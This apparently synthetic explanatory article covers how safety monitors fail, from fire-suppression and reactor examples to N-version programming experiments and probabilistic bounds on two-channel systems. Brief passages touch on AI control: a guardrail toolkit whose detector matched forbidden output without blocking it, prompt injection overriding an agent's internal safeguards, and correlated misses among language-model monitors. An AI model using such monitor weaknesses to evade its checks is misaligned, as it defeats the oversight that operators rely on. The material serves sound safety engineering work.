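# Reliability of monitors that check other AI or software components

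## What a monitor does and how it can fail

A monitor is a component that checks a running component, called the monitored component, and raises an alarm or intervenes when something is wrong. Nuclear reactors, aircraft and cars all have monitors, and companies that deploy AI systems use them to block an output or halt an action before it does harm. Engineers add a monitor because they do not fully trust the monitored component, but the monitor can fail too. Engineers have therefore long been advised to keep the monitor small, test it thoroughly and make it depend on as little else as possible. Such a monitor does not necessarily deserve more trust than a complex one, however, because it may be too crude for the job.

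The thermostat in a restaurant's deep fryer keeps the oil at cooking temperature. If it sticks, the oil can overheat and catch fire, so the hood holds a fire suppression system with a heat detector, a cylinder of extinguishing agent and a valve that cuts off the gas. The fryer is the monitored component and the suppression system is the monitor. Once the gas is off and the oil is cooling, the kitchen is in a safe state, meaning a harmless condition that the monitor can bring about. Some systems have no safe state. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, notes that stopping immediately can itself be dangerous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or touching something.

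### How monitors fail

The simplest failure is a miss, in which the monitored component fails dangerously and the monitor does not act on it. For example, cooking oil catches fire and the suppression system in the hood does not discharge. Coverage is the share of the monitored component's dangerous failures that the monitor both detects and averts. If a detector trips only after the flames have reached the ceiling, it has detected the fire too late to avert the failure, so that fire counts against the monitor's coverage.

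A false alarm is an alarm or intervention when nothing dangerous is happening, as when the heat of a busy evening sets off a kitchen's fire-suppression system and ruins the food. Because dangerous failures are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. Suppose a component fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, and its monitor has 99% coverage but also trips on 1% of the uses in which nothing is wrong. In a million uses, the component fails 1,000 times, and the monitor averts 990 of those failures but also raises 9,990 false alarms. About ten in eleven alarms are false, so an operator will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

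Coverage treats every dangerous failure alike, which suits a valve better than it suits a camera. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, object that a machine-learning system can be partly right (it finds three pedestrians out of four) and that some of its errors matter much more than others. They propose to score the safety of what follows from each output, and to average the scores over the conditions in which the system operates. Write S for that average. Then:

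- safety gain = S(with the monitor) − S(without it)
- residual hazard = S(a component that never errs) − S(with the monitor)

A monitor's safety gain is the hazard it removes, and the residual hazard is what remains. Together they equal the hazard of the unmonitored component. Safety gain can be negative, since a wrong intervention can increase the hazard. The availability cost is the amount of useful work the monitor's interventions prevent.

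Few people who run machine-learning systems could supply these figures. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, covering the monitoring of data quality and response times as well as safety. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation of it, and only nine evaluated it in live use.

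A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. A cook notices a broken fryer within minutes, but if the fire-suppression cylinder in the hood leaks empty, nothing seems wrong until there is a fire. Engineers call this a latent fault. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, describes one in NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for putting rules around language models. A detector found a forbidden pattern in the model's output and reported it, but the code lacked the link needed to turn the match into a block, so the output went through. Liao confirmed 18 breaks of this general kind in 11 software projects by running the versions before and after a repair on the same planted test material. In 14 of them, the break affected a decision to block, interrupt, filter or redirect something. Eight arose where the software had begun to support a new kind of input or data stream that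 the monitor did not yet cover. Liao chose cases that were easy to reproduce, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common such breaks are.

Finally, a monitor can damage what it watches. A fire suppression system that sprays water on burning oil will spread the fire, even though its detector worked correctly. A monitor that can act on its detections can also act on incorrect ones.

### The regress

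If a component needs a monitor because it can fail, then the monitor needs one too, for the same reason. In the technical report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point with the example of a designer who cannot remove the risk of fire, adds a suppression system, and then has to deal with the hazard that the system fails. A gauge can sound a buzzer when the system's cylinder loses pressure, but the gauge can stick. In practice, engineers test monitors at intervals or, as in the electronic throttles of cars, add a second component that tests the monitor continually, but these tests can also fail.

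The regress might be harmless if each layer makes failure rarer. Suppose again that the component fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, and that each layer of monitoring stops 99% of the failures that get past the layer below. Harm would then occur once in 100,000 uses with one layer, once in 10 million with two and once in a billion with three. The rate would never reach zero, but it would soon be low enough for almost any purpose.

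This arithmetic assumes that a failure which defeats one layer is no more likely than any other to defeat the next. A common-cause failure violates that assumption because one cause defeats both the monitor and the component it monitors. The cause can be a physical part, such as an electrical circuit that feeds both, or a misunderstanding. If the kitchen's designer overestimated the temperature at which the oil ignites, and set both the thermostat and the heat detector by that figure, both will work as designed while the oil burns. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communication, calibration and power as things that supposedly redundant components may share.

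Common causes of failure dominate the result even when they are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of the component's dangerous failures has a cause that also disables every monitor. Harm then occurs at least once in a million uses, however many layers there are. The two-layer system, which would fail once in 10 million uses if failures were independent, fails more than ten times as often, and a third layer makes almost no difference. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore reject multiplying failure rates, which would imply that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands together fail only once in 100 million. They argue that testing cannot feasibly confirm that failures are independent and that there is no strong reason to expect them to be, since some situations are hard for any system to interpret. Experiments with independently written programs have also produced evidence against the assumption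 of independence.

Each extra monitor adds its own false alarms, and the added complexity brings new faults. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that many accidents come from unexpected interactions among components that each meet their specification. The regress of monitors checking monitors can end only at a component that people trust for some reason other than being checked by another monitor. The usual proposal is that this component should be simple enough for people to understand completely.

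### Why engineers prefer simple monitors

A monitor may be called simple because it has few lines of code, few functions, few dependencies (the other software, sensors and power supplies it needs to work), or a short specification. A monitor that is simple in one of these senses is often not simple in another. A ten-line program may call on an enormous library; Bloomfield and Rushby mention projects that install a whole library to get a few trigonometric functions. "Sound the alarm if a pedestrian is in the way" is a short specification, but a program that meets it will probably contain a large neural network.

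Computer security supplied the classic statement of the preference. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a panel to work out how. The panel's report, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, builds on the idea of a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

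- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access.
- It is "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness someone can assure.

The mechanism must resist tampering because it protects nothing if an intruder can alter it. It must also always run. Anderson reasoned that if the designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must resist tampering and be small enough to analyse. Everything a monitor has to trust therefore counts toward its size. Size matters because the whole system's security depends on this one mechanism, so somebody has to be able to establish that it works correctly in all cases.

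Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call on GCOS III, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. If GCOS III itself was counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis, and friendly attackers had already broken into it in several trials. Such teams had succeeded every time, but Anderson considered these trials a poor way to establish trust, because a failed attack would only have left the system's security unknown.

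Three years later Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information. The first was "economy of mechanism", which means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. This is good advice for any design, but they had a particular reason for applying it to protection. Ordinary users don't try improper ways of getting at data, so they don't notice or report flaws that would allow it. Somebody has to find those flaws by inspecting the software line by line, which works only if the software is small. The same holds for the leaking cylinder in the kitchen, and for most monitors that seldom have to act. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that focusing too narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can lead to false confidence in the system as a whole.

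*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies these three requirements to AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Safeguards inside the agent, such as written instructions to the model, fail all three. The model may not follow them, hostile text in its input can override them, and nobody can verify a safeguard whose effect depends on a neural network that nobody can inspect. The paper concludes that the monitor belongs outside the agent, where it does not depend on the model's compliance.

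This literature contains three arguments for simple monitors, and some are stronger than others. One is that a smaller program contains fewer faults. This is plausible as a tendency, but a single fault in the wrong place can make the monitor miss a problem, and a designer who shortens the program by removing functions may also reduce its coverage.

The possibility of full analysis is a better argument, because testing alone can't establish very high reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby give the figures for airliners, where critical failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failure, they can expect only even odds that it will run that long again without one. To support the airliner figure, they would have to test for about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. If they are already 95% confident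 from examining the design that the system has no faults, they can extrapolate from the same failure-free test to a period about ten times as long. Many monitors need only meet a more modest target, perhaps one failure in 1,000 demands. Tests can then supply more of the evidence if they reproduce the real conditions of use, which is difficult. Even for a simple monitor, analysis can establish only that the program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong.

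The remaining argument for simple monitors, that they share fewer causes of failure with the component they check, holds only for monitors with few dependencies. Having few lines of code does not reduce the number of shared causes. For example, a five-line monitor that reads the same temperature probe as the thermostat it checks will go wrong whenever the probe does.

### Two outlooks on AI components

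All this assumes that a simple monitor is adequate, which is often doubtful with AI. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two outlooks on the assurance of systems that contain AI. Assurance means giving good reasons to believe that a system will cause certain harms very rarely or never. The dependability outlook is to trust the AI components as little as possible and surround them with less complex monitors, the last of which are conventionally engineered and assured and contain no AI. The trustworthiness outlook is to seek assurance of the AI components themselves through careful training, internal safeguards and automated examination.

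The best reason for the dependability outlook is that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a component when failures must be extremely rare. Engineers also have to understand how the component works, and they do not understand trained neural networks in the necessary detail. A well-understood monitor lets them make strong claims about the whole system while assuming very little about the AI. For example, if an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can determine its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back.

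Self-driving cars are a hard case for monitors, and they provide the best argument for the trustworthiness outlook. The hazards are other cars and pedestrians, which a monitor can't easily recognise well without machine learning. A monitor without machine learning can brake hard for an obstacle ahead, but it will miss other hazards, and passengers may not tolerate its interventions. If the monitor needs AI to perceive the world, someone has to justify trusting at least that much AI.

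Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the dependability and trustworthiness outlooks are both needed, and that practice lies on a spectrum between them, depending on how much a safety argument relies on the AI components. Their account is not neutral, since they work near the dependability end, complain that the trustworthiness outlook often fails to assess harms realistically, and invite others to write up the trustworthiness end. But the designs they favour draw on both outlooks. In these designs, an AI monitor that nobody can fully assure sits between the AI system and a crude monitor that engineers can assure. The safety case does not rely on the AI monitor, which is there to make emergencies rarer, so that the crude monitor brakes hard seldom enough for people to tolerate it.

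## Two experiments on independent programs and self-checks

Bloomfield and Rushby's warning against multiplying failure rates follows from a general rule of probability:

P(both fail) = P(component fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the component has failed)

If a component and its monitor each fail once in 1,000 demands, they fail together once in a million demands only if their failures are independent. If the monitor fails on a tenth of the occasions when the component does, they fail together once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. For software, the best-known evidence on whether failures are independent comes from an experiment in which 27 people each wrote their own version of the same program.

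### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The experiment tested N-version programming, in which several people or teams independently write a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority's answer. With only two versions, each monitors the other, and a disagreement raises an alarm. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways used a pair of programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. Because writing every program several times is expensive, the method was mostly limited to safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with multiple versions again now that language models have made programs cheap.

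Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write part of a simple anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar echoes, worked out which of 15 conditions they met (for instance, whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson fixed ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work, and answered questions only by e-mail to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

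Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure whenever any of 241 yes-or-no results was wrong or the program hit an error, such as trying to take the square root of a negative number. Even by this strict standard, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed about 700 times, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or just under 1%.

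To test for independence, they took each program's observed failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, and worked out how often programs should coincide in failing if they failed independently. For any one input:

- P₀, the chance that no program fails = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)
- P₁, the chance that exactly one fails = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]
- the chance that two or more fail = 1 − P₀ − P₁

If the programs failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would be expected to fail on fewer than 130 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Chance variation can't explain the gap between the predicted and actual counts, since the standard deviation of the predicted count is only about 11. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, which measures the gap in standard deviations, was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject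 independence at the 99% level.

Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than others. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. Given how often each program failed, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one if the failures were independent. If the California program had been used to monitor the Virginia program, it would have failed every time it was needed.

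Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The shared faults they had analysed all involved both universities, which suggests that they did not arise only from classmates picking up the same bad habits. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line if the angle is 180 degrees. That omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 failures were on inputs that also made the first program fail.

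Knight and Leveson attributed both mistakes to a weak grasp of numerical analysis and geometry; neither came from the specification. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also suggested that testing might increase the proportion of remaining faults that programmers share, because compilers and tests may catch slips peculiar to one programmer, such as a wrong variable name.

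### The objections

Advocates of N-version programming objected to the result, particularly Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections, with some irritation, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis complained of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and he and Lyu called the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement for the experiment, and the students had done their own testing beforehand. Experience also did little to prevent coincident failures. A participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming wrote a program with faults whose failures coincided with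 those of a student who had no professional experience.

The critics also said they had obtained a different result in a UCLA study with Honeywell, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program, each in a different language. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because a voter compares outputs and different faults can make programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, many of the faults behind coincident failures had looked unrelated, and some lay in quite different parts of the programs. The UCLA study had not tested for independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the six programs little room to differ.

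Joseph's objection about voting is stronger. He argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors on the same occasion, because otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. That is a good answer for an aircraft, which has to keep flying, but a weaker one for a railway signal, which still turns red if two programs give different wrong answers. The 1,255 coincident failures may therefore overstate the danger for a monitor that can bring about a safe state. But the programs' results were all yes or no, so two programs that got the same result wrong had to agree. Later work repeated the voting separately for each result and obtained the same figures.

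A better-managed project might still produce fewer coincident failures. Knight and Leveson did not deny this, but said someone would have to show it by experiment. The closest to such an experiment is *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a study led by David Eckhardt at NASA in which Kelly himself took part. It ran 20 programs, written at four universities by a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs, and its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the original 27 programs and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures.

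Knight and Leveson stressed that their result applied to one problem, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. That limits how far the result generalises to large systems, but it matters less for monitors, since the usual advice is to keep them about that small. The programs had passed their tests and rarely failed, yet they failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

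### Checks inside the program

Writing a whole second program to monitor the first takes a lot of work. It takes less work to add self-checks, which are small monitors inside a program that test its results as it runs. For example, a self-check might test that a computed distance is not negative.

*The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall, 1990) reports an experiment in which 24 graduate students, hired from the same two universities, wrote self-checks for the anti-missile problem. Each student first wrote checks from the specification alone, then received one of eight existing programs, read its code and added more checks. Three students worked separately on each program.

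The participants differed greatly in their ability to write effective checks. Some checks could have caught a fault but were in the wrong place in the program, and many raised false alarms. Some of the added code introduced new faults. Checks written from the specification alone were generally less effective than a combination of these and checks written after looking at the code, which suggests that writing a good monitor may require studying the component it monitors.

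The self-checks' one clear success was exposing faults that had gone unnoticed when 28 versions of the program were compared on a million inputs. This is probably because a self-check can examine a program's intermediate results, whereas a voter compares only the final ones. For a voter to compare intermediate results too, every version would have to calculate them in the same way, which would leave little reason to write more than one. But a self-check that reads a program's internal variables depends on how the program is written, so it may stop working when somebody rewrites the program. It can also corrupt the program it was meant to protect.

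### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical explanation in 1985, and Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended it. Its central idea is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other program failed too.

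To make this exact, imagine all the programs that a team might have written for a given specification, with the probability of each. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the chance that a program drawn from this collection fails on x. Averaging θ(x) over the inputs that occur in use gives p, the chance that a program fails on a random input. Now let teams A and B each write a program separately. On any fixed input their failures are independent, so the chance that both fail is θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of that product, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

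P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other. In Eckhardt and Lee's version, both teams work in the same way, so θ_A and θ_B are the same function and the covariance is the variance of θ. Unless every input is equally hard, this variance is positive, and the programs will on average fail together more often than the product predicts, even if the teams have no contact.

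Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and that a program fails on a hard input one time in ten, but never on an easy one. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or once in 1,000. Two such programs both fail on a hard input one time in 100, so their joint failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000. The product of their overall failure rates, p_A × p_B, is only one in a million. The covariance accounts for the other 99 in a million, so multiplying the two rates misses almost all the joint failures.

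Littlewood and Miller allowed the teams to work differently, so that they might find different inputs hard. If only half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the joint failure rate in the example falls to once in 20,000. If none are, the programs never fail together and the covariance is slightly negative, which is better than independence. This is the theoretical reason to have teams use different methods, or to have a monitor measure a different physical quantity, instead of just keeping the teams apart. It is also relevant to language models that monitor AI agents, because the monitors' misses may be correlated.

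### What diversity still gives

In the worked example, a pair of programs fails ten times less often than one program alone, even though it fails a hundred times more often than multiplying the two failure rates would predict. The real programs followed the same pattern. Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that two of their programs picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. Multiplying would have predicted fewer than one. Voting among three programs also helped. Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three, against 0.0007 for one program, and in the NASA study voting cut the rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

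These are averages over many possible groups, but an engineer has to vouch for a particular one. Pairing the Virginia program that failed 323 times with the California program that failed on the same inputs would have gained nothing over using the Virginia program alone. Littlewood and Rushby see ample evidence that diversity improves reliability in some average sense, and they cite the long record of Airbus flight controls, with apparently no critical failure where diversity was used. But they find very little evidence of how large the improvement is, even on average.

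An engineer also cannot multiply the two failure rates and then add a safety margin for correlation. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that research has found no simple way to put an upper limit on the correlation, so assessors have to evaluate the pair as a whole. In the paper's example, one program is known to fail once in 1,000 demands and the other once in 2,000. Multiplication would give a joint failure once in two million demands. In a test of 10,000 demands, the first program fails ten times and the second five times, but they never fail together. If the assessor began by treating every joint failure rate from zero to one in 2,000 as equally likely, a rather pessimistic assumption, then after this test the assessor can be 95% confident only that the programs fail together less than about once in 5,500 demands.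 That upper limit is about 360 times the rate given by multiplication.

More testing would narrow the gap only to a point. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems require. Multiplying two probabilities can still be legitimate when one of them is the chance that a very simple component contains any fault. This idea grew out of the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor.

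## The Sizewell B reactor: a complex protection system with a simple backup

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, has two systems that monitor its reactor and can shut it down in an emergency. Either system can put the reactor into a safe state, whatever the other does, so the backup doesn't need to detect whether the primary system is working. In some other designs, a simple component takes over only when a complex one has failed. According to the book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, such a design also needs a perfect way of telling whether the complex component is working.

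The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software. Besides deciding when to shut the reactor down, it tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts to stay available as much of the time as possible. These useful features make the program large, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults. The requirement was instead a limit on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when the reactor needs shutting down. Littlewood and Rushby give the limit as 10⁻³, or one failure in 1,000 demands.

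The secondary system does much less and is hard-wired, so it does not depend on software to work correctly. It is simple enough that somebody might claim it has no design faults. A regulator would have good reason to doubt that claim, but might accept that it is very probably true. One of the two authors had struggled with this assessment in the early 1990s, and their 2012 paper shows how to combine "very probably has no faults" with "fails at most once in 1,000 demands". The paper leaves out failures caused by broken parts, which can disable either system, because engineers understand them better and expect them to matter less than design faults.

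### Failing on one demand and being imperfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem of correlated failures by using a different probability for the backup, its probability of imperfection. This is the probability that the backup contains any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. They call a backup perfect if it would never fail dangerously, however long it was used.

Call the primary system A and the backup B. Let p_A be A's probability of failure on demand and p_B be B's probability of imperfection. If the primary works, the reactor shuts down. If the primary fails but the backup is perfect, the reactor still shuts down. The two systems can fail together only if the primary fails and the backup is imperfect, so the argument runs:

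1. P(system fails) = P(system fails, given that A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect)
2. P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
3. P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)
4. Therefore P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Line 2 replaces a probability with 1, which means assuming that an imperfect backup fails every time the primary does. This is very pessimistic, since a real fault might affect only one demand in a million. But assuming the worst case removes the need to estimate how strongly the two systems' failures are correlated.

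Line 4 relies on the difference between a failure and an imperfection. The primary fails on a particular demand, while an imperfection in the backup is a property of its design and is the same on every demand. If the backup *failed* today, that would suggest that today's demand was hard, and the primary would be more likely to fail too. But knowing only that the backup has a fault somewhere gives no information about today's demand, just as a manufacturing defect in a car's spare tyre does not make a puncture more likely. So once p_A and p_B are given, the primary's chance of failing is p_A whether or not the backup is perfect.

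The argument would not work with every property of a whole design. For example, engineers might prove mathematically that the backup meets its specification. This proof is evidence that the backup is perfect, but the backup could still fail if the specification is wrong. The argument therefore could not ignore the case where the primary fails and the backup has such a proof, because that case could still be dangerous.

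The bound is an average over all the backups that the same kind of development process could have produced for the same problem. For Littlewood and Rushby, p_B is the share of those backups that contain a dangerous fault. If p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands. On the pessimistic assumption, however, no individual plant would fail at that rate. Of every 100 plants, 99 would never fail and one would fail once in 1,000 demands, as if it had no backup.

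### What the assessor does not know

In practice, nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly. This uncertainty is like doubt about whether a coin is fair, which shrinks as the tosses accumulate. The next toss is also uncertain, but no amount of study can change that, even if the coin is known to be fair. The argument for multiplying p_A and p_B deals only with this second kind of uncertainty. An assessor must also allow for doubt about the values of p_A and p_B.

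An assessor's doubts about the two systems may be linked even though a failure of the primary and an imperfection in the backup are not. For instance, if the primary fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that its designers misunderstood what the reactor needs and that the backup's designers made the same mistake. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* considers whether an assessor can reasonably treat the two doubts as independent and answers "likely no". If they are linked, the covariance problem returns in the assessor's beliefs rather than in the programs' failures.

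Littlewood and Rushby argue that only shared causes can link these beliefs. Hard demands should not, because an assessor who sees the primary struggle with one kind of demand has no reason to doubt a proof about the backup that covers all demands equally. They put the assessor's probability that a shared cause exists into one number, C, and assume that, if one does, the system fails on every demand:

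P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates of p_A and p_B. Because C is small, the factor (1 − C) makes almost no difference, and leaving it out is conservative. The bound is then C + P_A × P_B.

Engineers can estimate P_A with random tests, which can support values down to about 10⁻⁴. The tests must present each demand as often as it would occur in real operation, and engineers must be able to tell reliably whether the system passed. P_B comes mainly from analysing the backup's design. If the final tests or the analysis reveal even one dangerous fault, engineers have to abandon the claim that the backup is perfect and replace all of it. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. Much depends on how close small systems come to having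 no faults.

C is the hardest to justify from evidence, so Littlewood and Rushby borrow a figure from regulators. British assessors commonly set a claim limit, which is the lowest probability of failure they will let anyone claim for a system, however good the evidence. The limit for a single system is usually around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby think a figure as low as 10⁻⁷ might be defensible for two systems that share almost nothing, but they use 10⁻⁵ to leave room for any other links between the assessor's beliefs.

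The table shows how the bound depends on the backup if C is 10⁻⁵ and P_A is 10⁻³.

| Probability that the backup is imperfect (P_B) | P_A × P_B | Bound on system failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (certainly imperfect) | 10⁻³ | 1.01 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0 (certainly perfect) | 0 | 10⁻⁵ |

A backup that assessors are 99% sure is perfect cuts the bound about fiftyfold, from roughly one in 1,000 to one in 50,000. Further analysis that raises their confidence to 99.99% lowers it only to about one in 99,000, and even a certainly perfect backup would leave it at one in 100,000. With P_B at 10⁻⁴, nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes, so a tenfold cut in C would reduce the bound about ninefold, while a tenfold cut in P_B would reduce it by less than 1%. A simple backup therefore greatly reduces the bound even if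 the case for its perfection is fairly modest. After that, giving the backup separate sensors, or checking that the requirements cover the reactor's real hazards, would help more than a more rigorous proof.

Littlewood and Rushby offer two interpretations of this limit. It may be a warning against claims of extremely high reliability, especially those that need a tiny figure for shared causes. Or their method may be too crude for such systems, because C combines real shared causes, which may be very rare, with links between the assessor's beliefs. They do not choose between the two.

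Rushby explains in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* that the probability of imperfection can also save work on a single system. A system fails only if it has a fault and the fault is triggered, so its probability of failure is the probability that it is imperfect multiplied by the probability that it fails if imperfect. Nuclear assessors have traditionally relied on random tests alone, and demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ that way is very expensive. If analysis of the design showed that the probability of imperfection was below one in ten, the tests would only need to support 10⁻³.

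### Nearly perfect backups and linked doubts

Tests are a poor way to show that a backup is perfect. A long series of passed tests would look the same whether the backup had no faults or had one that shows up once in 100 million demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues report in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (2017) that, on the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless run of successful tests would not increase confidence that the backup is perfect.

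They therefore relax the requirement. A backup is quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is below some very small number ε, chosen so that it will probably behave like a perfect one for its whole life. Their example is a reactor protection system that faces about two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of getting through all 100 demands without a failure, ε should be about 10⁻⁴. If p_B now stands for the chance that the backup is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

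P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

The new term covers the case in which the backup is quasi-perfect but fails anyway. If ε is zero, the formula reduces to Littlewood and Rushby's, but even a small ε can raise the bound considerably. With p_A at 10⁻³, p_B at 10⁻² and ε at 10⁻⁴, the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 11 times the original product. An ε that is small enough for one reactor's lifetime is therefore too large to support a claim of 10⁻⁵ for the two systems together.

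A smaller ε requires more testing. Zhao and colleagues illustrated this with figures from Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. With ε at 10⁻⁶, ten million demands without a failure reduce the upper limit on p_B from 78% to about 0.01%, while the corresponding limit for strict perfection stays at 76%. But after 100,000 demands the limit for quasi-perfection is still 74%, and few projects could run many more tests than that.

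The other difficulty is that C is partly a convention. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found a way to do without it, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴. The claims multiply to 10⁻⁸, and the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%. The assessor can therefore be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million, however closely the two beliefs are linked.

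This leaves a 15% chance that the system is worse than that, and it might be far worse. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor is 95% confident that the primary fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that the backup has less than a one-in-100 chance of not being quasi-perfect. The assessor's average probability of system failure could still be as high as one in 20, because in the worst case there is a 5% chance that both claims are wrong and the system fails on every demand. If the assessor is also certain that the primary fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and that the backup has at most a one-in-ten chance of not being quasi-perfect, the worst case falls to about five in a million. Most of the improvement comes from these two certainties, so the assessor needs good grounds for them.

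A reviewer of the paper doubted that this would help in practice. Assessors who won't describe their beliefs in full, for fear of legal consequences if they are wrong, may be no more willing to put numbers on parts of them. Zhao and colleagues concede that the task is still difficult, but reply that an assessor who cannot supply even these few numbers should not make a claim.

They also make a good case that the usual alternative, multiplying the failure rates claimed for two complex systems, is worse. Nobody can show that the caution in the two rates outweighs the correlation between the failures, so the result may not be cautious even if each rate is very cautious, contrary to an argument they had seen. The product p_A × p_B does not have this problem, because it is certainly an overestimate if p_A and p_B both are.

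### The backup for the UK EPR

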